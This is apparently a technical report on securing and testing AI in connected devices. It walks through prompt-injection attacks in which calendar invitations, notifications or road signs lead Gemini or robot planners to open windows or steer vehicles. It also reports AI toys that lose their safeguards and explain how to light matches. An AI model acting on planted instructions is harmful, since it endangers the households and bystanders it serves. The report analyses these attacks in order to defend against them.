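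Remote attestation lets a server check which firmware and model a device is running. The server sends a random number, and the device calculates a short fingerprint of its firmware and model. The device signs the fingerprint and the number with a key that never leaves the chip, and the server compares the fingerprint with the approved one. The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an old answer. Sen and Dasgupta warn that managing the keys is difficult when a fleet includes many kinds of hardware. The operator must also decide what happens to a device that gives a wrong answer or none. The supermarket freezer, for example, could ignore the AI's commands and fall back on its thermostat.

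A trusted execution environment is the most burdensome protection because it is slow and has little memory. Nayan and colleagues found that large models do not fit, so developers protect only part of the model. A quantized model consists of whole numbers and the scales that convert them back to real values. One design that Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe keeps only the scales in the protected area, so an attacker who copies the rest lacks the scales needed to convert the numbers. Some newer microcontrollers have a small protected area that can hold a few layers.

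About half of the defence papers in the review address model theft, but none addresses adversarial inputs, which are the subject of roughly a third of the attack papers. Manufacturers have good commercial reasons to pay for secrecy, but owners gain more from checks that the right model is running, and should assume that a determined attacker already has a copy. A door lock that is safe only while its AI model stays secret should not be approved.

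### Whether anyone has done this outside a laboratory

There seems to be no public record of criminals or states using Rowhammer, emission measurements or a quantization backdoor against the model in a connected device. Copying the model is the attack closest to practice, because researchers have done it to apps on sale in ordinary stores, with tools that anyone can obtain. Nayan and colleagues observe that most defences for model files come from industry, and take this as a sign that theft is a real and serious problem. This evidence is indirect, since companies also protect themselves against attacks that have not happened. Nayan and colleagues know of no industry defence against the theft of models through emissions and similar leaks, which suggests that companies are not yet worried about it.

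The lack of reports is weaker evidence here than for the refrigeration attacks, where staff found thawed food the next morning. A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, and the owner of a camera with a backdoor would probably blame a missed visitor on an ordinary error. Few owners could check, because they have no record of what the model should be. Keeping a fingerprint and a copy of each approved model costs almost nothing and would let an investigator check whether the device was still running it.

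## Limiting what language-model assistants can make devices do

A device can run exactly the model its manufacturer approved and still carry out a stranger's command. A language-model assistant receives its provider's rules, the user's request and whatever it has looked up as one sequence of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by planting instructions in text the assistant will read. To act, the model outputs a tool call, a short piece of text that names a function and its settings, and ordinary software then carries it out, for example by opening a shutter or moving a robot. The attacker doesn't need to break into the shutter, because it receives a valid command from its owner's account.

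### From a calendar invitation to an open window

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated this on Google's Gemini in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, using their own accounts and appliances, including a motorised window. An attacker needed only the victim's email address.

1. The attacker sends a calendar invitation with the planted text in its title. Depending on the user's settings, Google Calendar may add it automatically.
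2. The user asks Gemini about upcoming events.
3. The component that reads the calendar returns the titles, including the planted text, to the main model, which plans and calls tools.
4. Gemini lists the events, and the user thanks it.
5. The main model follows the planted text, which named a word of thanks as its cue, and calls the Google Home tool. The window opens.

The attack needed the delay because Google had barred the calendar component from launching the home component directly. But the calendar component's output still entered the main conversation, where it could influence what the main model did next.

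The same method turned on the boiler and the lights. Attacks in other scenarios deleted appointments, leaked email subjects and streamed the user's video through Zoom. The researchers rated 14 scenarios by combining impact with likelihood. They report that 73% of the risks were high to critical, although only 10 of the 14 ratings they list, or 71%, are in that range. Opening the window was rated critical, because a burglar could climb through it or someone could photograph the resident, while turning on the boiler and the lights was rated high. The likelihood score measures how easy an attack is, not how often anyone attempts it.

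Google learned of the findings in February 2025. By late June it had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifier models that try to detect planted text. In a statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had sent the company videos of the techniques working.

Nassi and colleagues estimated that a full set of defences would make such attacks unlikely, because an attacker would need AI expertise, many graphics processors, inside knowledge and months of work. But the defended system's likelihood rating, the average of six scores from 0 to 3, was 1.17, just under their cutoff of 1.2. One more point on any score would return the attack that opens a window to high risk.

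A retest cast doubt on those assumptions. Yair, who works at the security company SafeBreach, reported a new attack to Google in August 2025, less than two months after Google's statement. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) reports that the old attack failed every time. By trial and error, Yair found that Gemini would still open the window if it had just asked the user whether to do so and the user had said yes. He therefore used text in ordinary message notifications to put this question into the conversation in a form the user would not notice, next to a harmless question that the user did hear. Gemini treated the answer to the harmless question as consent to open the window.

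The new attack again controlled home appliances. It also stored false information in Gemini's long-term memory and scheduled recurring tasks, which the 2025 attacks had failed to do. Google confirmed in November 2025 that an improved classifier blocked the new attack. According to TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*, Google made the fix on its servers, and the researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the attack in the real world.

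### Signs that a robot reads as orders

A robot whose planner is a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, can read text in front of its camera, so an attacker can use a sign to give it instructions. Unlike adversarial patterns, which make the model misread an image, this attack depends on the model reading the sign correctly, so better reading can increase the danger.

For *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that searches for the sign wording, colours and placement most likely to change such a model's decision. They tested the signs on images the program had not used in its search, and then on a small laboratory car facing an obstacle. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

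| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone chooses a landing place | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone identifies a car to follow | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Car chooses a driving action | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Laboratory car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Laboratory car, sign beside it | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

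GPT-4o, OpenAI's larger model, did better without a sign but worse with one, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better text recognition. In one case, its output warned that the car might collide with something, then gave the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. The signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, so bystanders may not understand them.

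The attack's success depended on the sign's wording and colours. GPT-4o ignored a sign that read "Go Onward" while pedestrians were crossing. In the landing task, signs with carefully chosen colours but poorly chosen words succeeded 6.3% of the time, signs with well-chosen words in plain black and white 25.5%, and signs with both well-chosen words and colours 72.8%. The attacker was also assumed to know the instructions the manufacturer had given the model. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) investigates attacks that do not depend on knowing what the user has asked.

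For the laboratory car, the researchers counted the commands the model gave in response to photographs from the car's camera, rather than collisions. In a simulated flight, the model's choice did steer the drone, and a sign diverted it to a roof covered in debris in 92% of runs. Both models are now old, and the percentages do not apply to newer ones or to humanoid robots. Planted instructions may also spread between machines. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, found that they could pass from one robot agent to others when the agents shared parts of their prompts.

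### Toys that talk and remember

Most AI toys move very little, but a child can act on what a toy says. PIRG, a US consumer group, tested seven of them for its 2026 holiday report. All seven gave some information about where to find dangerous household objects such as matches, knives and bleach, and two gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match, according to CBS News' *Maryland group shares annual "Trouble in Toyland" list ahead of holiday shopping*. Two also discussed sexually explicit topics.

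The Alilo Smart AI Bunny and the GoLabs AI Panda at first treated the tester as a child but lost that context as the conversation went on. KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* reports that the safeguards weakened after about 20 minutes in the Bunny and 30 to 40 in the Panda. Switching the Panda off and on did not restore them because it stored earlier conversations, so the context from an older sibling's conversation could carry over to a small child. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed listings for the flagged products.

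Adult testers had to question the toys at length to get the explicit material, so the results do not show what a typical child would hear. Getting the toys to talk about matches sometimes took less questioning. In WSB-TV's *Would you like to learn how matches work?*, the Bunny once refused to say where matches were and another time suggested a kitchen drawer, so a single refusal in a demonstration is weak evidence of a safeguard.

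Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) examined the Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 toys in January and rated the overall risk of AI toys "Unacceptable". The Miko 3 has since improved, as PIRG found by November that parents could turn off its chatbot and keep its games. In *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, Mortimer (2026) counted at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing.

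The conversations have also leaked. In January 2026 two researchers opened the management console of Bondu, a toy for children aged three to nine, by logging in with an ordinary Google account. *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* (Thacker, 2026) lists what they could see, including transcripts, children's names and birth dates, and what each child liked. They could also update the toys' firmware. In a letter to the company, US senator Margaret Hassan (2026) put the number of exposed transcripts at more than 50,000. Bondu took the console down within ten minutes of receiving the report, and its logs showed no other intruder.

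Nine months later, another researcher gained access to about 13 million conversations from some 68,000 Eiliko robots, according to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026). The data included profiles of more than 31,000 children in the United States. In a test described in Origo's *13 millió beszélgetéshez férhettek hozzá* (2026), the researcher remotely changed one robot's memory and answers, and the robot then insisted that the Earth is flat. The toy's memory is part of its model's input, so an attacker with this access can put instructions there directly instead of hiding them in an invitation.

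### Five defences and what they cost

#### Separating untrusted text from planning

In a separated design, the planner, which is the model that chooses which tools to call, never receives the text of an email. Another model reads the mail and returns only values in a fixed form, such as a date and a time. The software can still show the original message on the screen. This design is less flexible because the assistant can no longer carry out a request like "do what the plumber's email asks".

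Google's separation was partial, and the 2025 attack used the free text it still allowed through. SafeBreach argues that attackers will keep finding ways in while one model handles both kinds of instruction. Neither team tried to break a fully separated assistant, so the argument for full separation is based on its design.

Separation is harder for robots, which have to read some signs. A camera component could report only obstacles and official signs from a fixed list, but it would then ignore a handwritten "wet paint" sign. A compromise is to let any other text make the robot more cautious but never less. This would stop a sign from sending a car into an obstacle. However, *AuthGuard-R* (2026) cites attacks in which plausible false warnings keep a robot stopped. That is probably tolerable for a robot that delivers groceries, but less so for one that carries medicine around a hospital.

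#### Permissions for each device

An assistant that has no access to the door lock cannot open it, even if planted text persuades the model to try. The user has to use the lock's own app instead. A server or home hub must enforce this restriction, because the model may not follow an instruction that forbids unlocking.

Restricting an assistant's access to a device fails if the assistant can still control that device indirectly. For example, if an existing routine unlocks the door whenever the hall light comes on, an assistant allowed to switch on the light can also unlock the door. Nassi and colleagues also used Gemini to reach the phone's browser and Zoom, so a permission list that covers only home devices is incomplete. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that AI devices may store access tokens for email, calendars and home controls, and advises households to keep a list of the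 accounts and apps that control their devices.

#### Confirmation for physical or irreversible acts

Asking users to confirm each action takes a few seconds and spoils hands-free use. People who see twenty requests a day also stop reading them. Google's version failed in the SafeBreach test because the assistant took consent from the same conversation that the attacker could write into.

A safer design requires the user to confirm a command by tapping a button on their phone, and does not accept a "yes" spoken to the assistant. Ordinary code builds the button's label from the command that is about to run, for example "Open bedroom window", so planted text cannot change the wording. An attack may still succeed if the user taps out of habit. Nassi and colleagues also suggest a countdown with a cancel button, but only as a last resort, because it relies on the user to notice. They recommend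 an undo button too, which helps with a lamp but cannot remove a burglar who has already entered through an open window.

#### Hard rules outside the model

A rule such as "never heat above 24°C" applies regardless of what the model has read, though it also blocks the occasional exception the user might want. Safeguards inside the model are a poor substitute for such rules, as the long conversations with toys show. When a rule blocks a command, a fallback controller can take over.

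Rules about physical limits do not catch a command that stays within those limits but is wrong. In one CHAI test, lettering on a civilian car led the model to identify it as the police car it was looking for. A drone that followed the wrong car would break no speed or height limit. A harmful plan can also consist of harmless steps. Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (2026) gives the example of a robot that puts someone's medication in a cardboard box and then throws the box away. Researchers at Binghamton University, who had previously used a backdoor to make a robot cut a model hand instead of an apple, built a checker called PROTEA that reviews each step in light of earlier ones. But PROTEA is itself a language model, and its developers call it "reasonably accurate", which is too weak a guarantee for it to be the only safeguard on a robot using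 a knife.

Classifiers that look for planted text inconvenience the user least, apart from false alarms. Google's 2025 defences included one, but the August attack still got through until Google improved it. These classifiers are worth having against copied attacks, but an approver should not grant a device more authority because of them.

#### Local-only control

A voice controller that runs on a hub in the home and has no access to mail, calendars or the web never receives most of the text that attackers plant. It also keeps working when the internet fails. However, the household can no longer control devices remotely or ask questions such as "when should I leave for my appointment?", and the assistant probably becomes worse at understanding loosely worded requests. The manufacturer also can no longer fix a fault in every home at once.

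Running a model locally does not protect a device from malicious instructions if the model still reads text written by strangers. InternVL2.5 is an open model that a manufacturer could run on its own hardware, and printed signs still changed many of its decisions. A laser aimed at the microphone, as in the experiments by Sugawara and colleagues, would also still inject voice commands.

### Worked example: lights, a boiler and a door lock

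Suppose a household wants one assistant to control its lights, boiler and front door. The assistant also reads the family calendar. A home hub limits what the assistant can make the devices do, and those limits apply whatever commands the assistant sends. The figures below are illustrative.

| Command | Assistant's authority | Limit enforced by the hub |
|---|---|---|
| Switch or dim the lights | Runs unasked | One change per lamp every few seconds |
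| Set the heating to 16–21°C | Runs unasked | Schedule resumes after two hours; four hours a day in all |
| Set the heating to 21–24°C | Needs confirmation | Same time limits; nothing above 24°C |
| Change the hot-water temperature | Never | People set it by hand at the boiler |
| Lock the door | Runs unasked | The door always opens by hand from inside |
| Report whether the door is locked | Runs unasked | No web links for the rest of the conversation |
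| Unlock the door or add a door code | Never | Key, keypad or the lock's own app |
| Create or change a routine | Needs confirmation | No routine may include a "never" command |

After the assistant reads a calendar entry, message or web page, the hub also requires a tap on the phone for every command that normally runs without confirmation, until a new conversation begins. Nothing from that material may enter the assistant's long-term memory, because any text an attacker planted in it would then carry over into the next conversation.

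An attacker might send a calendar invitation containing instructions for the assistant, which reads them when someone asks about the day's events. If the instructions lead the assistant to try to turn off the lights, a button to confirm the action appears on the user's phone, giving the user reason to wonder why. If they lead it to try to set the heating to 30°C, the hub rejects the command. The assistant can't unlock the door because it has no command for doing so.

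The user might mistakenly tap the heating button for a permitted temperature. A 24-kilowatt boiler running at full power for four hours uses 96 kilowatt-hours of gas, which costs €9.60 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Without the four-hour daily limit, a scheduled task could restart the boiler every two hours until the family came back from holiday. An attacker could instead hold the house at 16°C, which matters if someone frail lives there, but only for the same four hours a day.

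The rule about web links exists because an assistant that only reads private information can do as much harm as one that controls devices. Nassi and colleagues leaked the titles of meetings by having Gemini open a web address that contained them. The same method could reveal to a burglar that the door is unlocked.

On most days, the household would see a confirmation only when someone wanted the lights changed after checking the calendar, or wanted the house unusually warm. The arrangement also catches ordinary errors, such as a misheard "21" that becomes "24". The most noticeable loss is that the household can't ask the assistant to let a visitor in. The household could allow this with a PIN typed into the lock's own app, but anyone with the app open could use it to unlock the door directly.

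Many products will not offer such fine settings. If linking an account gives an assistant control of every function of a device, the household can link the lights and leave out the lock. Linking the boiler is reasonable if its own thermostat enforces a maximum temperature and a time limit that the assistant cannot change.

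## Measuring reliability before release and in use

The household in the last example could set every limit correctly and still wake up in a cold house. If the thermostat's sensor has aged and reads 21°C in a room at 18°C, the heating stays off, and a check on commands would find nothing wrong. Failures like this happen without an attacker, and a manufacturer can estimate their rate before release and keep measuring it afterwards.

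### Why devices in use differ from the one tested

*What changes after deployment?*, a 2026 survey of learning on very small chips, attributes sensor drift to ageing, temperature changes and mechanical stress. If the probe in the supermarket freezer reads 0.5°C lower each year, after four years the display will show −18°C when the air is at −16°C, and every temperature limit in the controller will take effect two degrees too late. Comparing the probe with the limiter's separate probe would reveal this, unless both are the same type and drift together. A technician should therefore check both against a calibrated thermometer, perhaps once a year. Plausibility checks need enough tolerance for the drift expected between visits, but any extra tolerance hides false readings. The survey also describes pressure sensors that learn their own correction from occasional reference measurements. This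 reduces the number of visits, but a bad reference measurement can make a good sensor worse.

Cameras deteriorate too. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists dust that leaves dark spots on the image sensor, and salt and humidity that corrode the seals. In a road test in *VALISENS* (2025), an object detector's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.65 with a clear lens to 0.54 with a broken one and 0.28 with a leaf over part of it. A partly covered camera is harder to notice than a dead one because it keeps sending pictures, and the model keeps producing answers from them. Buyers should ask whether the device can detect a dirty or blocked lens.

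Devices that run the same model can also disagree. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) mounted five phones in front of a screen in a darkened room and ran one image classifier on their photographs. Accuracy was similar on all five, between 59% and 64%, but for 14% to 17% of the pictures, at least one phone's result was right and at least one was wrong. The classifier even labeled two photographs taken a second apart by the same stationary phone as "bubble" and "water bottle". Much of the disagreement came from image compression and the processing that turns the raw sensor signal into a picture. The processors and operating systems made no significant difference.

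These phones came from five manufacturers, so units of one product should disagree less. But manufacturers sometimes change a component during production, and Cidon and colleagues cite reports of phones sold as the same model with different image processors. An approver should ask which hardware revisions the supplier tested. Training on slightly altered copies of each picture cut the disagreement by up to about 75%, so the supplier can reduce it.

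A production fault can make some units much worse than others. In November 2025 Abbott (2025) announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors, which people with diabetes wear on the skin, could show falsely low readings. It traced the fault to one of several production lines. The correction covered about 3 million sensors in the United States, according to MedTech Dive. The American Hospital Association's *FDA issues most serious recall for certain glucose monitor sensors* reports 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem. Tests on units from the other lines would have missed the fault, so test samples should include every line. Any model that recommended insulin doses from these readings would have given bad advice, however well it had scored on correct data.

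#### The same accuracy with different answers

Compressing a model can change its answers without changing its accuracy. Suppose a camera's original model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. The compressed model gets 15 of those 900 wrong but correctly classifies 15 images that the original got wrong. Both models score 90%, although 30 answers have changed. If the 15 newly misclassified images all show people in dark coats, the camera has become worse at recognizing such people, even though its accuracy score is the same.

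In *Before the Flip*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) compressed a model that answers questions about pictures to 4 bits per weight. Its accuracy barely changed, but 265 of its 9,000 answers (2.9%) were different. The underlying scores also moved towards those the model gives when an average image replaces the real one. Such a shift can affect a device even when the top answer stays the same. For example, if the score for "person" drops from 0.91 to 0.79, "person" is still the top answer, but a floodlight with a threshold of 0.8 would stay off.

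The side-by-side test for quantization backdoors will also find these errors if the supplier checks every changed answer. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how far a small decision model can shrink, adds a useful control by rerunning the uncompressed model with its inputs grouped and ordered differently, to count how many answers change without compression.

#### Old versions

A well-tested model protects only the devices that have received it. *CROSSCON* (2024) cites an analysis of 1,061,284 IoT devices whose installed firmware was 19.2 months old on average. The phone apps that control such devices also fall out of date. *When Apps Outlive Vendors* (2026) checked 37,783 of these apps collected in 2021 and found that 23,900 had left Google's app store and another 8,690 had not been updated for more than two years. By that count 86% were abandoned, though this probably includes apps that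 manufacturers replaced with new ones. A supplier's accuracy figure usually describes the latest model, so buyers also need to know what share of devices in use runs it.

### How many alarms are false

Suppose a security company has 2,000 cameras, each of which judges 10,000 scenes a day for weapons. That makes 20 million judgements a day. With one false alarm per million scenes, which is very accurate, the system still raises 20 false alarms a day, or 7,300 a year. If a real weapon appears once a year and the system detects it, the share of alarms that are real is

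1 / (1 + 7,300) = 0.014%

For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to one in 7.3 billion scenes. Requiring the detector to see the weapon in several consecutive frames removes random errors, but an umbrella that resembles a rifle will probably still resemble one in the next frame, so people have to check the alarms. Checking twenty a day takes only a few minutes, but a reviewer who wrongly confirms 1% of them would send the police to 73 false emergencies a year, compared with one real one.

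Baltimore County's public schools in Maryland use Omnilert's weapon detector. According to The Baltimore Banner, the state's inspector general for education found that the system monitors 9,500 cameras and had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, fewer than 1% of which required a call to the police. If it checks 10,000 scenes a day from each camera, as in the example, it raises well under one false alarm per million scenes. It could therefore be more accurate than the imaginary detector even if almost all its alerts are wrong.

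On 20 October 2025 the system flagged a Kenwood High School student holding a bag of crisps. The timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) starts with the alert at 7:04 pm. Safety staff had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal, who had not seen the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Police arrived at 7:23 and drew their guns on the student.

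Omnilert blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, while the inspector general blamed the position and angle of the student's hand. Either way, the human check caught the error within two minutes. It didn't stop the police because the unchecked alert had gone to fifteen people, some of them only for information. The principal had opened the alert on a phone and enlarged the picture, and the inspector general found that doing this can cause a user to miss the text message with the cancellation. A better design would show the alert only to reviewers until one of them confirms it, and would replace a cancelled alert on the screen instead of sending a separate message. WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School weeks later, where they found no weapon.

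### How much testing supports a claim

A supplier may report that a device passed every test. What this proves depends on the number of tests. If each trial fails with probability p, then n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a device completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is close to 3/n when that bound is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the device may still fail up to 1% of the time. To support a claim of less than one false alarm per million scenes, the supplier needs three million scenes without one. A single false alarm during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the same claim would need about 4.7 million scenes.

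The 2,000 cameras classify three million scenes in under four hours, but the test requires independent trials, and a camera watching an empty corridor records almost the same scene thousands of times. A few varied days of recording at many sites provide better evidence than a long recording from one site.

Test conditions must also match the conditions of use. If 30 of 3,000 trials without a failure took place in snow, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1% overall but about 10% for snow. The overall figure is valid only where it snows about as often as in the test. An approver should ask for the number of trials and failures in each condition that matters, including darkness, a dirty lens and a weak battery. Engineers must also keep some test data out of training. If they retrain the model on the images it got wrong and then test it on the same images, passing proves almost nothing.

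Some evidence from medical devices links limited testing to recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) compared 950 AI-enabled devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the agency's recall records. Sixty of the devices accounted for 182 recalls, and 43.4% of these came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared by the usual route, which does not require tests on patients. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for the others (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

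This is good evidence that validation and recalls are linked, but weaker evidence that validation prevents recalls. Lee and colleagues relied on public summaries, and a company may have run tests that it did not report. Publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push such companies to launch early, but larger sales would also reveal more faults. The study left out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, so it probably undercounts faults. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) also found more recalls among devices with missing information on clinical studies. Their sample of 903 FDA-authorised devices presumably overlaps with the 950. Most AI products on the FDA's list analyse scans in hospitals, so the exact ratios may not apply to a heart monitor worn at home.

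### When a whole fleet fails at once

All these calculations treat failures as independent. Devices that depend on the same staff, server or update can fail together, and tests on single devices will not show this.

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they would sometimes also request confirmation from a remote worker. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. More than 1,500 cars stalled for two minutes or longer, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), and roadside crews or tow trucks had to retrieve 62. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline.

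KQED reported that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles. A team that size can quickly fall behind when cars ask for help more often. If each request takes an operator one minute and 1,500 cars each ask once an hour, 25 requests arrive per minute, which 70 operators can easily handle. If each car instead meets a dark traffic signal after every three minutes of driving and asks for help each time, requests exceed the 70 per minute that the operators can answer. Each car then gets an answer about every 1,500 / 70 = 21 minutes, driving for three of them and standing still for about 18. Waymo's cars asked at only some signals, so the real delays would have been shorter on average.

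Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a software fault in the cars. That seems right for each individual car, since stopping to request help is a reasonable fallback when it can't tell how to proceed. But when hundreds of cars do this at once, they block the streets, so designers should also consider what happens if every unit uses the fallback at the same time.

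ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that Waymo can now alert its whole fleet to a regional outage, so cars need not ask for human confirmation at dark signals. This removes the queue of requests, but it also removes a human check, and a mistaken alert would reach every car. Waymo still has trouble with unusual events. KQED reported that on 4 July 2026 more than 30 of its cars got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show.

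#### Devices that stop without a server

Two months before the blackout, on 19 and 20 October 2025, many household devices stopped working because of a fault in a data centre system they had no direct connection with. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains the fault. Amazon's cloud business runs several copies of a program that keeps the internet addresses of a large database service up to date. One copy, running late, overwrote a new list of addresses with an old one. Another then deleted the old list as outdated, which left the service with no addresses until engineers repaired it by hand.

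AWS restored the addresses in under three hours, but the disruption lasted more than fourteen. One internal system had so many servers to reconnect that its attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added more work to the queue. AWS had no established recovery procedure, so it limited incoming work and restarted machines. A device fleet can cause a similar overload if every unit reconnects as soon as a server returns. Each unit should wait a random time before retrying, and longer after each failure.

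During an Amazon cloud outage, users reported that Ring doorbells and Alexa speakers had stopped working, according to OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025). Eight Sleep beds, which heat and cool the sleeper and can raise the mattress, also malfunctioned. Some stayed hot, others stayed upright, and one owner had to unplug the bed, according to 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds*.

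Eight Sleep's *Making the Pod outage-proof* describes the backup the company then built. The owner can use the phone app over Bluetooth to switch the bed on or off, change its temperature and lower it flat. The AI feature that adjusts temperature during the night stays off because it relies on cloud computing. If the bed loses Wi-Fi, the backup starts automatically after five minutes. If the cloud fails, the company's incident team has to enable the backup for the affected beds, so it still depends on staff noticing the outage and having a working way to reach the beds.

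Before approving a product, a buyer should test it once with the router unplugged and once with Wi-Fi on but the manufacturer's servers blocked. In both tests, the device should keep its basic function, stop anything that could cause harm, such as heating, and recover without help. For a heater or a medical monitor, each test should last at least as long as the Amazon outage.

### After release

Testing cannot cover every season, site and production batch, so the manufacturer needs a routine for finding and reversing faults in the field, starting with a log. For each decision, the device should record the time, the score, the command, whether a person overrode it, and the model, firmware and hardware versions. A unit with a slow radio link can store the log and send daily totals. *Wactorz* (2026), a system for managing AI agents and models on edge devices, identifies each model version by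 a fingerprint of its file and records who changed the version in use and why. The log should also keep a small random sample of raw inputs, including scenes in which the model reported nothing, so that the manufacturer can find visitors it missed. Owners have to agree to this, and the samples need a deletion date.

#### Drift alarms

Monitoring a model's error rate can reveal distribution shift, but it requires reliable labels, which *Performance Drift Detection in Machine Learning as a Service* (2026) describes as costly, slow and difficult to obtain from scattered devices. For example, a camera that misses a visitor receives no label recording the mistake.

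The usual substitute is to compare recent inputs with the training data. *Wactorz* does this with several measures, one of which is the population stability index. It sorts readings into groups and adds up, over the groups,

(a − e) × ln(a / e)

where e is the group's share of the training data and a its share of recent readings. Suppose 80% of the training scenes were bright and 20% dark, and that this week half are dark. The index is (0.5 − 0.8) × ln(0.5 / 0.8) + (0.5 − 0.2) × ln(0.5 / 0.2) = 0.14 + 0.27, or about 0.42. A common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.25 as a large change.

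Such an alarm will go off every autumn as the evenings darken, even if the model works well in the dark. It will miss a new staff uniform that confuses the model but is as bright as the old one. When the alarm goes off, the best response is to label a few hundred recent images by hand and measure the error rate again. A blocked lens usually affects one camera, so comparing each camera with its neighbours can help distinguish a dirty lens from a change in the weather.

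| What the logs show | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| One unit drifts away from its neighbours | Dirty, damaged or ageing sensor | Clean, recalibrate or replace it |
| One production batch is worse | Component or factory fault | Stop shipping it and consider a recall |
| Many units get worse just after an update | New model or firmware | Roll back |
| Many units get worse without an update | Distribution shift | Limit what the AI may do, then retrain |
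| Many units fall silent together | Shared server or network | Check that the fallback has taken over |

#### Shadow running

Before a new model controls anything, it can run beside the old one on the same inputs while the device ignores the new model's output. In *Wactorz*, people label some of the inputs, and the system reports each version's false alarms per day and the share of real events it caught. The operator sets in advance how much better the new version must be, for how many days and on how many labelled inputs. Without such a rule, the operator may be tempted to end the trial as soon as the new version does well.

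Shadow running does not show the consequences of the new model's decisions. If the new freezer model would have delayed a defrost, the old model still runs the defrost on time, so the ice that would have built up never appears. The device also needs room for both models. A microcontroller that barely holds one can send a sample of inputs to a gateway that runs the new version. The gateway should use the same compressed file that will ship.

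#### Staged updates

The manufacturer should then send the update to a small part of the fleet and wait to see whether faults appear. If a fault has a 0.1% chance of disabling each device, the chance that it appears at least once among n devices is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63% for 1,000 devices and 95% for 3,000. The same fault would disable about 2,000 devices in a fleet of two million.

| Devices in the first stage | Fault in 1% of devices | Fault in 0.1% | Fault in 0.01% |
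|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

These figures assume that somebody notices the fault. If only half the faulty devices report it, the first stage needs 6,000 devices for the same 95%. The manufacturer should choose devices at random from every hardware revision and climate rather than rely on employees' own, which tend to be new and well connected. The stage must also last long enough, since a fault in a monthly cleaning cycle will not appear overnight, however many devices take part.

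Comparing the devices before and after the update can mislead, because conditions may change in the same week. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) warns that the data shifts during the comparison period and that drift may already have corrupted the new version. For example, a model retrained on pictures from dirty lenses may learn to ignore people seen through clean ones. The manufacturer should leave a random group of devices on the old version and compare them with the updated devices over the same days. A security patch for a flaw that attackers are already using may justify much shorter stages, despite the higher risk of faults.

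#### Rollback and recall

To undo a bad update, a device has to keep the previous version and return to it if the new one crashes or fails a self-test. It should never delete the version it is running, which is roughly the mistake that emptied Amazon's address list. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) argues that a model and the data processing it depends on must be rolled back together. If the new software scales brightness from 0 to 1, the old model expects 0 to 255, and only the model is restored, it would receive every scene as black.

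Rollback conflicts with the rule that a device should refuse old versions with known flaws. One solution is for the manufacturer to test the old model with the patched firmware, then sign the model again under a new version number and pair the two. Rollback also doesn't help when conditions have changed, since the old model may suit them even less than the current one.

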